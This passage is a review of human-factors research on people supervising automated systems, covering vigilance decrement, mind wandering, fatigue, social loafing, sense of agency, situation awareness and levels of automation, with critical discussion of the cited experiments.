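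The other family of theories attributes poor monitoring to too little demand. On this view, a dull task can't hold people's attention, so they begin to respond automatically and think about something else. *Bridging Exercise Science, Cognitive Psychology, and Medical Practice* cites evidence for this too: people who have more unrelated thoughts during a watch also have more lapses, and their nervous systems show signs of relaxing as performance declines. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* notes that older versions of the theory, based only on low arousal, had trouble explaining why people find monitoring tiring and stressful.

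Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed a different explanation, that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands little of it. An operator who has had almost nothing to do would then have less capacity when the machine fails, and could struggle with a failure that would have been manageable on a busy day. The driving studies described earlier challenge a strong version of this idea, because drivers whose cars steered for them completed many more small tasks on a screen and so evidently had attention to spare. But they may also have looked at the screen for longer, so a fair test has to measure how much people get done per second of looking.

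The two families are hard to choose between because researchers can't measure a mental resource directly, and both can explain much of the same evidence. Mackworth's telephone call seems unlikely to have restored much of a slowly depleted resource, though it does give people a pause. In an 18-minute task described in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, sensitivity fell by about 1.1 standard deviations without feedback and 0.4 with it. If people had simply run out of resources, it is not obvious why information about their scores would help so much. But feedback didn't remove the decline, so motivation probably isn't the whole explanation either.

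Resource-control theory tries to combine the two. In this account, the total supply of attention stays about the same during a watch, but people gradually lose control over where it goes, and more of it drifts to their own thoughts. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* tests this idea and reports that control of attention declined together with vigilance. This would explain how a task can be both boring and exhausting, because keeping one's mind on something dull takes effort.

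The disagreement matters in practice because giving operators another task will make things worse if they are overloaded but may help if they have too little to do. The psychologist Peter Hancock has objected that the decrement is largely a product of badly designed tasks, which would make it a mistake to treat it as a fixed human limit. Klein and Feltmate expect no single theory to explain the decrement fully, since several causes probably operate at once and to different degrees in different jobs.

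### Thinking about something else

Mind wandering is the drift of thought from the task to something unrelated, such as dinner or an old conversation. Estimates of the time people spend mind wandering range from 24% to 60% (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017, *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*). It becomes more common when a task is easy, familiar and long, as supervising a good machine is.

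Gouraud and colleagues describe an experiment by Casner and Schooler in which pilots flew landing approaches in a simulator and answered occasional questions about what they were thinking. When the automation did more and the pilots had no reason to interact with it, they thought more about unrelated things. They could have used the freed time to plan the rest of the flight.

This suggests a link with complacency. Operators who trust a machine may decide that it needs less attention and let their minds wander, so a more reliable machine would cause more mind wandering. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018) tested that prediction with 16 volunteers from a French aerospace laboratory. The volunteers watched an autopilot steer a simulated drone around obstacles, which appeared about every 45 seconds. They clicked to acknowledge each manoeuvre and pressed another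 button if the drone was about to hit something. Each person did two sessions of about 50 minutes on different days. The autopilot chose the wrong side in 27 of 67 cases (40%) in one session and in 5 of 67 (7%) in the other.

About every two minutes, participants reported on a second screen whether they had been thinking at that moment about the task, about something related to it, such as their own performance, or about something else. They also rated their trust in the autopilot and the mental effort the task required.

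People trusted the better autopilot more (3.8 out of 5, against 2.9) and found it a little less demanding to supervise, but their minds wandered to unrelated things about equally often with both. The share of answers reporting unrelated thoughts rose from 30% in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. Another third of the answers in the last ten minutes reported thoughts about the task but not the immediate job, so people were concentrating on the immediate job only about a fifth of the time.

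The 2018 experiment separates trust in a machine from attention to the task, which the idea of complacency tends to combine. An operator may distrust a machine and still daydream while watching it. In other experiments, people chose to check the raw data more often when the machine was unreliable, but the 2018 experiment found no sign that unreliability also keeps their minds on the task.

The lack of a difference between the two autopilots is weak evidence, though. With only 16 participants, whose amount of unrelated thinking varied widely, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. Even the better autopilot was wrong once in 14 decisions, far more often than any real one. Gouraud and colleagues also suggest that complacency may take much longer than 50 minutes to develop. Their volunteers were new to the task, while professional operators may have supervised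 the same system for thousands of hours.

When people's minds wandered, their pupils were slightly smaller than when they reported being focused (3.75 millimetres instead of 3.93) and they blinked more often, which suggests they were taking in less. They also rated the task as less demanding, although it had not changed. Gouraud and colleagues think people may have been relying on an out-of-date impression of the task.

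The experiment can't show whether wandering thoughts make people miss a machine's errors. Only a handful of questions came shortly after an obstacle, and none of those coincided with a missed collision. People caught 87% of the poor autopilot's errors and 92% of the good one's. The paper attaches these figures to the wrong autopilots, which would mean that people caught 23 errors out of 5. An orange circle appeared around an obstacle when the drone came too close, a kind of warning people don't get when a detector misses something. Even someone whose mind was wandering therefore had a good chance of noticing.

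### Long waits and long sessions

Dull monitoring work can wear on an operator both because the session is long and because it may include long gaps when nothing requires a response. These effects are easy to confuse, and Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, designed an experiment to separate them.

Twelve volunteers in their twenties and early thirties supervised an autopilot on a simplified display of altitude, speed, heading and flap position. The values wobbled constantly, and now and then the autopilot made a larger change to one of them that lasted three seconds. The change was correct if it went in the same direction as the previous one, even on a different dial, and wrong if it went the other way. The volunteers pressed one of two keys to report whether it was correct, so they had to notice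 each change and remember the direction of the previous one.

The wait between changes varied from 8 to 92 seconds. Short waits were the most common, to keep the chance of a change about the same however long a person had already waited. Otherwise, people would have learned that a change was due after a long wait and might have got ready for it. The task took about 90 minutes, with a short break in the middle, and cameras recorded the volunteers' eyes. Ficarella and colleagues analysed the four seconds before each change, when the screen showed only wobble.

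The table gives approximate sizes worked out from their fitted models.

| | After a 92-second wait, compared with 8 seconds | At the end of the session, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | about a quarter of a second slower | no clear change |
| Accuracy | no clear change | no clear change |
| Rapid eye movements | 10% fewer | no clear change |
| Length of each fixation | 3% longer | 6% shorter |
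| Number of blinks | 17% fewer | 60% more |
| Length of blinks | no clear change | 20% longer |
| Eyelid opening | no clear change | 2% narrower, but uncertain |

After a long wait, people moved their eyes less and kept them fixed on one spot for longer, which Ficarella and colleagues call disengagement. As the session went on, people blinked more often and for longer, a common sign of tiredness. Fixations and blinks changed in opposite directions in the two cases, so a long wait and a long session evidently affect people differently.

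Researchers who study drivers make a similar distinction between causes of fatigue, as in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*. Active fatigue comes from continuous demanding work, passive fatigue from monitoring with little to do, and sleep-related fatigue from lack of sleep or being awake at the wrong hour. The tired eyes at the end of Ficarella's task fit passive fatigue. But the volunteers responded as quickly and accurately at the end as at the start, so there was no vigilance decrement, though the break may have helped.

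It is less certain that the volunteers had mentally disengaged after a long wait. Nobody asked them what they were thinking about, and a person who has not pressed a key for 90 seconds may be slower just because their hand is not ready. The delay, a quarter of a second, was also small. It would matter to a driver, but hardly to most people who supervise an autopilot.

The analysis excludes the trials on which volunteers gave no answer, about a tenth of the total, and these may include many of the most important failures. Each change lasted only three seconds, so someone whose attention had drifted could have missed it altogether. If such misses became more common after long waits, the reported results would understate the effect.

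Ficarella and colleagues also tested whether the eye measures could predict a slow response before it happened. Their best result was 56% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. That is much too weak for a machine that adjusts its level of help whenever the operator's attention seems to drift.

Evidence from brain recordings is also unclear. In *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*, Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2022) recorded the brain activity of 18 people supervising a similar obstacle-avoiding aircraft. They expected alpha waves, a rhythm that often strengthens when attention drops, to be stronger by the end of the experiment, but early alpha activity was weaker. The task may not have been dull enough, since the aircraft chose wrongly 40% of the time and people had a break after every 25 decisions.

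### Sonar analysts awake for a day and a night

In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) studied sleep-related fatigue using data from 36 active-duty military personnel trained to look for threats on the seabed. In each of four sessions over 24 hours, participants searched real sonar images in which the researchers had hidden artificial targets. The sessions started at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day, and participants went without naps or caffeine throughout.

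Participants did one session without help, either in the first morning or in the evening, when they were rested. In the other three, a program drew dashed circles around possible targets, and participants accepted or rejected each circle. The program missed some targets and marked some harmless objects, at rates the researchers kept secret for security reasons. Participants also rated their confidence in every detection from 1 to 5.

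A wristband that estimated alertness from sleep and movement gave an average score of 83 to 87 out of 100 before the daytime sessions, 69 after midnight and 58 the next morning. Its makers treat scores below 70 as a sign of impairment.

| | No circles, rested | Circles, rested | Circles, after midnight | Circles, next morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 79% | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| Sensitivity (A′) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
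| False-alarm rate | 80% | 82% | 73% | 73% |
| Minutes to finish | 89 | 103 | 84 | 73 |
| How well confidence tracked accuracy | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Trust in the circles, out of 7 | – | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

(A′ is an alternative to d′ on which 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect. The false-alarm rates look shocking because of how the researchers counted. Empty seabed that a participant scrolled past without comment did not count as a correct rejection.)

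Rested participants found as many targets without the circles as with them and, if anything, finished sooner without them. Exhaustion didn't lower the hit rate either. The experiment can't show whether the circles protected tired people, because nobody worked without circles after midnight. In an earlier study by the same team, trained operators also kept up their performance through a night awake without circles, which suggests that the circles weren't the reason. Smith and colleagues think skill and practice are the more likely explanation.

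Practice also complicates the other results in the table, because the tired sessions always came last, after participants had already done the task twice that day. They may have finished sooner because they had become better at it, or because they wanted to go to bed. Each session had only five targets that counted towards the score, so a single miss lowered a participant's hit rate by 20 percentage points, and a modest decline would have been hard to detect.

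Participants did get worse at judging their own answers. The confidence figure in the table is the chance that a person was more confident about a randomly chosen hit than about a randomly chosen false alarm, so 0.5 would mean that confidence did not distinguish the two. It fell from 0.75 to 0.70 by the second morning. Confidence in hits stayed at about 3.6 out of 5, while confidence in false alarms rose from 2.1 to 2.5.

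This change is small, but on a real mission the ratings help decide which vehicle or diver inspects an object. A tired analyst who finds as many mines as before, but is more confident that rocks are mines, will send more vehicles or divers to inspect rocks. A supervisor who checked only the hit rate would miss the problem.

Trust in the circles fell too, although the program behaved the same way in every session. Smith and colleagues attribute this to fatigue, since participants did not report feeling more familiar with the system. But by the last session participants had also seen many more of the program's mistakes, and the experiment can't separate the two causes. Even as their trust fell, participants kept rejecting about a fifth of the correct circles and accepting about a quarter of the wrong ones.

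The study is better evidence about lack of sleep than about boredom. The participants controlled how fast they scrolled, could zoom in and measure objects, and had circles to judge, so they had far more to do than in Mackworth's clock test. Their sleepiness ratings were almost identical before and after each session, so the search does not seem to have made them feel sleepier. Every session also contained ten targets of one kind or another, whereas on real missions, according to Smith and colleagues, it is not unusual for an analyst to search an entire set of images and find nothing.

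## Effort and responsibility when the work is shared with a machine

An operator who is rested and has nothing else to do may still search less carefully because someone else has already searched the same images. Psychologists call this social loafing, which means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. In early experiments, people pulled less hard on a rope and clapped more quietly in a group than alone. Unlike complacency, which shows in how often people check, social loafing concerns motivation, so it could also affect someone who checks everything.

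*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) summarises the conditions that increase social loafing. People loaf more when nobody can tell their contribution from their partner's, when the partner is good at the task, when both do the same work, and when the task seems to matter little. Most of these conditions hold for an inspector who works after a good detector. The detector has already found nearly everything, so the inspector's effort hardly changes the result.

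Working with others can also make people try harder. They may make up for a weak partner, and they often do better at simple, familiar tasks when someone else is present. In one experiment on checking documents, people who followed a highly reliable checker spent less time and missed more errors, but those who followed a less reliable one did not (Cymek, 2024, *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*).

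### Circuit boards checked after a robot

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch tested whether people loaf when their partner is a robot. Forty-two students searched the same 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurry except inside a small window that moved with the mouse, so the software could record how much of each board a person uncovered and how long they took.

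Twenty-two people worked alone. The other 20 double-checked the work of Panda, an industrial robot arm that had supposedly photographed the boards and marked the defects in red. They could add missing marks and remove wrong ones. In fact, Panda only moved a webcam over some boards, and the researchers had placed the marks. These covered all 72 defects in the first 240 images but only 19 of the 24 in the last 80, so the robot appeared to catch 94.8% of defects over the session of about 90 minutes.

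People working alone found an average of 4.2 of the five unmarked defects, and people working after the robot found 3.3. But both groups uncovered about 90% of each image and sped up from about 19 seconds per image at the start to about 11 at the end. They also gave similar ratings of their effort, performance and how responsible they felt for the task.

The robot still helped a great deal. People working alone missed 19 of 96 defects, about a fifth. Assuming the inspectors left the robot's correct marks in place, they and the robot together missed only 1.7. They would have missed 0.8 if the inspectors had searched for the unmarked defects as well as people working alone did. The inspectors' weaker search therefore roughly doubled the number of misses, but that number was still very small.

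The evidence for the loss is fairly weak. It rests on five defects per person, and Cymek and colleagues seem to have used a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction (p = 0.029). A two-sided test on the same figures would give about 0.07, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The researchers also advertised the two versions as separate studies, so people knew in advance whether they would work with a robot. The groups may therefore have differed from the start.

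The scores also varied more among people who worked with the robot. If all of them had been equally likely to find each defect, the standard deviation would have been about 1.1 defects, but it was 1.6. Some probably searched as well as people working alone, while others missed nearly all five.

### Looking without seeing, or expecting nothing

Cymek and colleagues suggest that people who worked with the robot kept moving the window over the boards but paid less attention to what it showed. They call this "looking but not seeing", and earlier studies found similar lapses. In an experiment with an automated aid, some people opened all the information they needed to detect an error, missed the error, and afterwards had no idea what the information had been. In another study, most pilots looked at the autopilot's mode display but failed to notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

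This would be a form of loafing that ordinary measures of effort miss. The mouse window is a rough measure anyway, because the software counts a patch as inspected once the window has passed over it, even if the person was looking at or thinking about something else. Effort can also drop in only one part of a task. In *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices* (2023), people generally made worse choices with an AI helper than alone, mostly because those trying to avoid losses put in much less effort. They cut back mainly on fine-tuning a choice rather than on exploring new options.

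A simpler explanation is that people with the robot expected to find nothing. Someone working alone came across a defect in about a quarter of the images, while someone working after the robot went through 240 images, about an hour's work, without seeing an unmarked defect. By the rule of thumb given earlier, that person could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 image in 80 had an unmarked defect. In the last block, the share jumped to about 1 in 16.

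Expecting fewer defects could easily explain a drop of this size on its own. Suppose an inspector has a d′ of 3 and finds 85% of defects when a quarter of the images have one. If only 1 in 80 images has a defect and the inspector shifts the criterion by the amount that would be optimal for an ideal analyst, the hit rate falls to about half. People with the robot found 66%, so they may have been more willing to report a defect than the inspector in this example.

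This explanation doesn't require anyone to care less about the result. It also fits the equal search times, since a person can look at a faint line for just as long and decide it is probably nothing. But people usually search for less time when targets are rare, and that didn't happen here. The two explanations may also overlap, because someone who expects to find nothing may well take in less of what is on the screen.

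A third group could have helped show whether inspectors were loafing or had correctly learned that there was usually nothing left to find. This group would have worked alone on boards with no defects for an hour, then inspected boards with the same five defects. If they also found only 3.3, the robot's role as a partner would be irrelevant. False alarms would help too, because inspectors who want more evidence before reporting a defect should raise fewer of them, but the published results cover only hits. Making each inspector's misses traceable should help if people are loafing, but would do less if they have learned to expect few remaining defects.

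An earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis was also inconclusive. People filled gift bags with coloured cotton balls, alone or with a human or robot partner. They worked equally fast and accurately in every condition but tended to report the least effort with the robot.

### When the partner is another person

If loafing depends on having a partner, it should also appear when two people inspect the same images. Cymek tested this in 2024 with a task similar to reading mammograms. About 20 people in each group searched 320 noisy images for the letter E among Fs, again through a small movable window. Only a tenth of the images contained an E. The frame around each set of four images changed colour after 24 seconds and again after 36 to hurry people.

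Some people worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team of two. In the blinded experiment, the second inspector did not see the first one's marks. In the unblinded experiment, the second inspector saw marks that Cymek had placed to imitate an excellent partner. These marks covered every target in the first three blocks of 80 images and none of the nine in the last block.

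| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded: share of each image uncovered | 89% | 89% | 87% |
| Blinded: targets found, out of 9 per block | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Unblinded: share of each image uncovered | 89% | 91% | 87% |
| Unblinded: seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| Unblinded: targets found in the last block, out of 9 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Unblinded: false alarms in 320 images | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 |

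The blinded experiment showed no sign of loafing. If two inspectors each find 70% of targets and their misses are independent, they should find 91% together. Double-checking helps less if each relies on the other. In the experiment, teams found 71% of the targets, slightly more than the 64% expected from two people working separately.

In the unblinded experiment, second inspectors spent less time per image than first inspectors. This is not clear evidence of social loafing, which means trying less than one would alone, because second inspectors did not differ significantly from people working alone in time, area or targets found. Much of the gap came from the first inspectors, who seem to have worked a little harder than people working alone (p = 0.072), perhaps because they knew someone would see their marks.

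Second inspectors raised significantly fewer false alarms than people working alone. Cymek suggests that they wanted more evidence before marking anything, as one would expect of people who believe that few targets remain. But they had also seen many correct marks, which may have taught them what a real target looked like.

These results are hard to reconcile with the robot experiment, but the two experiments differ in more than the kind of partner. The robot kept marking most defects while it missed five, so nothing on the screen revealed its failure. The human partner's marks stopped altogether. About one image in ten normally had a mark, so 30 images in a row without one would happen by chance only about 4% of the time, and an attentive second inspector had reason to become suspicious. Second inspectors uncovered slightly more of each image in the last block, which Cymek attributes to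 their partner's misses. The task was also so hard that people working alone found only about a third of the targets, so a drop in performance would have been hard to detect.

Having other work to do seems to matter more. In two experiments that Cymek and Manzey published in 2022, people did three tasks at once, including checking the quality of chemicals. Second inspectors who received the first inspector's verdicts made far fewer checks and missed more faults than people working alone, while those who didn't receive the verdicts showed no loafing. Those who loafed did not put the effort they saved into the task that was theirs alone. If they had been short of attention, we would expect them to have used that effort there, so this is better evidence for a loss of motivation than anything in the robot experiment.

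When two people share monitoring, each may check less, which can remove nearly all the benefit of having a second person. Cymek describes an earlier study in which two people monitored the same automated chemical plant. Each made fewer checks than a person working alone, and together they did not cover significantly more of the automated decisions than one person did. The 2022 teams did better, finding more faults together than a single inspector despite the reduced effort.

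### Feeling responsible and feeling in control

People who worked after the robot found one defect fewer than those who worked alone, but said they felt about as responsible for the task, even though loafing might be expected to reduce that feeling. A supervisor could not have detected the loss by asking inspectors whether they took the job seriously.

People may feel more responsible when they work with a machine than with a colleague. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies of this effect. In the first, 302 people considered a case of discrimination in bank lending. They rated their own responsibility at 48 out of 100 when they worked with an AI and 41 when they worked with another person. The difference is small, and it is weak evidence about effort, because the study measured responsibility for harm and compared working with an AI to working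 with another person, not to working alone.

Responsibility is related to the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an outcome, which can weaken when other people are present. Participants in *Losing Control in Social Situations* reported less agency when another player was involved, however many points they lost, so they were not simply blaming the other player for bad results. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* cites similar findings for the presence of a robot. *Social Agency as a continuum* suggests that a weaker sense of agency may underlie social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when working in a group, but so far this is a theory.

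Asking people how much control they feel is easy but unreliable, so researchers also measure how people perceive time. When people press a button and hear a tone shortly afterwards, they tend to judge the gap as shorter than an equal gap after an involuntary movement. This is called intentional binding, and researchers take a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used this measure with an autopilot. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none with particular skill in flying, watched an aircraft follow a route on a screen until another aircraft blocked its path. Someone or something then had to choose a new heading, enter it with a scroll wheel and press a button to engage it. After 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, a message and a sound announced whether the manoeuvre had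 worked, and the participant estimated the delay. There were four levels of automation:

- The participant chose the heading, entered it and engaged it.
- The computer chose the heading, and the participant entered and engaged it.
- The computer chose and entered the heading, and the participant only pressed the button.
- The computer did everything, and the participant watched.

Each step towards automation lengthened the estimates and lowered people's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 3, of how far they had caused the manoeuvre. Participants pressed the same button at the end of the first three levels, so the button press can't explain the differences among those levels. How much a person had done before pressing it seems to have mattered. The effect appeared at the two longer delays but not at 0.75 seconds.

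Within each person, the estimates and ratings were closely correlated (−0.84 on average), but each correlation used only four points, one for each level of automation. Any two measures that change steadily with automation would correlate strongly, even if they were otherwise unrelated. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, also warn that people who notice several different conditions tend to rate them differently even if they feel equally in control in all of them.

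### When a less reliable aid strengthens agency

In *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023) varied whether a computer was worse than the participants at a task, about as good, or better. Their analysis covers 34 people who had to avoid a moving cloud of dots by pressing a left or right arrow key. On some trials they chose the direction themselves, and on others the computer chose for them. In half of the trials the computer also displayed its confidence in each direction.

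People underestimated the gap between their key press and a later sound by 159 milliseconds with the worst computer and 127 with the best, which suggests they felt a stronger sense of agency with the worst. The difference appeared only when the computer displayed its confidence (184 milliseconds with the worst, 121 with the best). Vantrepotte and colleagues think people put more mental effort into controlling their actions when the computer was poor, and that the displayed confidence helped them judge how much effort they needed. This would fit the drone pilots who looked at their gauges more when their alarm often missed failures.

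However, the experiment did not reproduce the central finding from 2012. When the computer displayed its confidence, binding was about the same whether the person or the computer chose. When the computer did not display its confidence, binding was stronger if the computer chose (156 milliseconds against 121). If binding measures the feeling of control, people felt more in control when the computer chose, which is hard to believe. The time estimates may reflect something else.

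### How far researchers accept the time measure

Many researchers treat binding as a sound measure. *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025), a meta-analysis of 75 published studies, calls it reliable and reports that it was stronger for more voluntary actions. But the effect also depended partly on the delay, which sense perceived the outcome, and whether the outcome was pleasant. Fundação Bial's *did you know the control you feel influences your action* (2025) describes another meta-analysis, of 21 studies with more than a thousand participants, which also found that binding depends on the consequences of an action.

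Critics doubt that intention has much to do with binding. In *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding*, Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024) compared voluntary movements, passive movements that participants did not make themselves, and external signals, all equally predictable. People judged the gap as shorter after either kind of movement than after an external signal, but no shorter after voluntary movements than after passive ones. They conclude that binding comes from combining information from the senses and predicting when something will happen. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* reaches a similar view from earlier studies and notes that where intention did make a difference, its effect was small.

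An earlier virtual-reality experiment found as much binding when people watched a virtual hand press a button as when they pressed it themselves. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, repeated it in three versions with 26 people each and found a difference. In every version, people judged the gap between the press and a tone as shorter when they pressed the button themselves, by 64, 36 and 32 milliseconds. Wiesing and Zimmermann don't know why their results differ from the original, though they suspect its hand-tracking equipment.

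Researchers also measure binding in two ways, which may not capture the same thing. In one, people watch a rotating clock hand and report where it was when they acted or heard the tone. In the other, people estimate the length of the gap, as they did in some form in both the autopilot and dot-cloud experiments. Wiesing and Zimmermann cite a study in which the results of the two methods were uncorrelated. The 75-study meta-analysis concerns the clock method, so it offers little direct support for those two experiments' findings. *A spatial-attentional mechanism underlies action-related distortions of time judgment* also concerns the clock method, tracing binding to shifts of attention around the clock face, so it does not directly undermine them.

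Binding is a reasonable supplement to asking people when comparing machine designs. It is a poor way to judge an individual operator during a shift, because the estimates are noisy, need many repetitions and interrupt the work. Participants in the 2012 experiment may also have judged time differently simply because they had been busier before pressing the button.

### Whether lower agency leads to missed targets

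One worry is that operators who lose their sense of agency, the feeling of being in control, will stop monitoring the machine. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, describe this loss as a proposed cause of people's difficulty taking over from a failed machine. Wen and colleagues make a similar argument about drivers. They cite experiments in which people paid more attention to objects they could control, and infer that drivers who feel in control of the car will notice more of what it does.

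This is plausible, but the evidence for the last step is indirect. Wen and colleagues also cite slower emergency braking with cruise control, which they attribute to drivers being less prepared to move and having to switch tasks. Berberian and colleagues left the link between agency and performance for future research.

The limited data show that agency and performance can move in opposite directions. In the dot task, people who chose for themselves were right 83% of the time with the best computer and 78% with the worst, although binding was weakest with the best computer. According to Vantrepotte and colleagues, Ueda's team found that moderate automation raised both performance and agency, but agency fell above about 90% automation while performance kept improving. Vantrepotte's team also describes an experiment in which people felt more in control when a computer ignored their mistaken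 commands, even though it carried out fewer commands.

These results come from working machines, and a person and a good machine can score well together even if the person wouldn't notice the machine going wrong, as the circuit boards show. To test whether a weaker sense of agency causes people to miss targets, researchers would have to change how much control people feel while keeping the machine's reliability and display the same, then count how many of its misses people catch. None of these experiments did that, so they show only that a weaker sense of agency often accompanies heavy automation.

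## Awareness of the situation and taking over when the machine fails

When a machine fails, what its operators know at that moment probably matters more than how much in control they feel. Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness. It consists of perceiving what is there, understanding it and predicting what comes next. A driver with good situation awareness sees a lorry's wheels touching the lane marking, realises that the lorry is drifting and expects it in the next lane within seconds.

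Operators who have been watching a machine do the work often have poorer situation awareness than people doing it themselves. They may be slow to notice that the machine has failed and unsure what to do once they notice, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, illustrate it with two airliner accidents. In one, a Boeing 747 was gradually losing an engine over the Pacific. The crew noticed nothing until the autopilot could no longer compensate, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before they recovered it. In the other, a Northwest MD-80 tried to take off from Detroit in 1987 with its flaps and slats in the wrong position. The system that should have warned the crew had failed, and all but one of the people on board died.

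The crew of the 747 suddenly had to fly an aircraft whose trouble the autopilot had masked, while the crew in Detroit never learned that anything needed correcting. Most experiments on taking over from a machine resemble the 747 case, but a missed mine or tumour is more like the Detroit case. This difference explains much of the disagreement about how much a machine can safely do.

### Why watching builds a poorer picture than doing

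Earlier sections covered some of the causes. Operators check the raw data less often when a machine is reliable, and their attention drifts during a long watch. The engineer Mica Endsley, whose three-part definition of situation awareness is the standard one, adds two causes that could affect even an operator who never looked away.

Automation can reduce an operator's awareness in two ways. It changes the feedback the operator gets, because a machine that corrects small disturbances also removes the signs that would have alerted a person to them, as the autopilot did on the 747. It also shifts the operator from active to passive processing. Someone who works out a plan has to find the relevant facts, compare the options and reject some of them, and remembers much of this afterwards, while someone who approves a finished plan can skip most of those steps. Similarly, psychologists have found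 that people remember words they have produced themselves better than words they have only read.

Kaber and Endsley describe the resulting job as that of a "passive information processor", who observes another controller's actions and accepts or rejects them. A sonar analyst reviewing a screen full of boxes does much the same.

Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the idea in 1995 by having students make navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that makes recommendations by applying stored rules. They varied how much control the students kept. When the system failed, the students had to decide for themselves, and those with low situation awareness took longer. Students who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause of the lost awareness.

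The students had only the navigation task to do, so they can't have lost awareness by attending to other work, as people did in the complacency experiments. Something about being given the answer seems to have been enough to reduce their awareness. The measured harm was a delay, though, and an experiment with students and one fairly simple task can't show how long the delay would be in a cockpit.

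Endsley later generalised this problem as the "automation conundrum". The more functions a system automates, and the more reliably it performs them, the less likely its operators are to know what they need to know and be able to take over. If this is right, a better machine doesn't solve the problem, and designers have to decide which parts of the work to leave to people.

### Ten ways to divide a task

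Kaber and Endsley tried dividing the work between the person and the computer instead of giving the computer everything it could do. They split a control task into monitoring the display, generating possible strategies, selecting one and implementing it. Assigning each part to the person, the computer or both gave them ten levels of automation. Under "batch processing", for example, the person generates and selects the strategy and the computer carries it out. Under "supervisory control", the computer does nearly everything, but the person shares the monitoring and can intervene.

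Thirty students then played four ten-minute rounds of a game in which coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and were penalised for those that reached the centre. There were always too many boxes to eliminate them all. In two of the rounds, the computer handed the whole task back to the student three times, for a minute each time. In the other two, the researchers froze the game at three random moments and asked questions about what was on the screen, what it meant and what would happen next. This freezing technique is the best-known way to measure situation awareness, because it doesn't rely on people's opinions of how aware they are.

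The students dealt with the most boxes when the computer only helped carry out decisions they had made themselves. They dealt with fewer when the computer also helped generate strategies, possibly because considering its suggestions added to their work. Whether the person or the computer selected the strategy made no significant difference. Students let the most boxes reach the centre when they worked entirely by hand.

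This suggests that a computer can take over the manual part of a job with little downside, while its help with thinking may not be worth having. But the coloured boxes in the game were all visible, so the experiment tested help with planning and acting much more than help with perception.

### Pooling 18 experiments

By the 2010s, these experiments had produced conflicting results. Some found that more automation made people worse at taking over, others found no difference, and a few favoured a medium level. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation in the same task, to test what Wickens calls the lumberjack effect. The name comes from the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls, and the idea is that a higher degree of automation improves results while the machine works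 but makes them worse when it fails.

Few of the original papers reported effect sizes in a usable form, so the team worked with ranks. For each experiment, they ranked the designs from least to most automated. A design counted as more automated if, with everything else equal, it acted at a later stage of the task or had more authority within a stage. They then ranked the designs by how well people did, giving two designs the same rank if the difference between them was not statistically significant.

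To compare the two orders they used Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of designs. A pair agrees if the more automated design has the higher score, and disagrees if it has the lower one. Without ties,

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs,

so τ is +1 if scores always rise with automation and −1 if they always fall. Ties call for a correction. If an experiment has three designs and only the most automated one stands out, two pairs agree and one is tied, and τ comes to 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82. The team averaged the values from all the experiments that measured a given outcome.

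| As the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average τ | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on the automated task while the machine works | 16 | +0.509 | 0.0005 |
| Performance by hand after the machine stops | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 |
| Workload, as people rate it | 12 | −0.242 | 0.056 |
| Performance on other tasks while the machine works | 8 | +0.291 | 0.042 |

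The benefit in the top row is well established, but the losses are much less certain. The tests were one-sided, so they could detect only a difference in the predicted direction. Ordinary two-sided tests would double the p-values, to about 0.06 for performance by hand and 0.10 for situation awareness. Of the nine experiments on performance by hand, five found that it got worse with more automation, three found essentially no relation and one found an improvement. For situation awareness, five found a loss, four no relation and two a gain.

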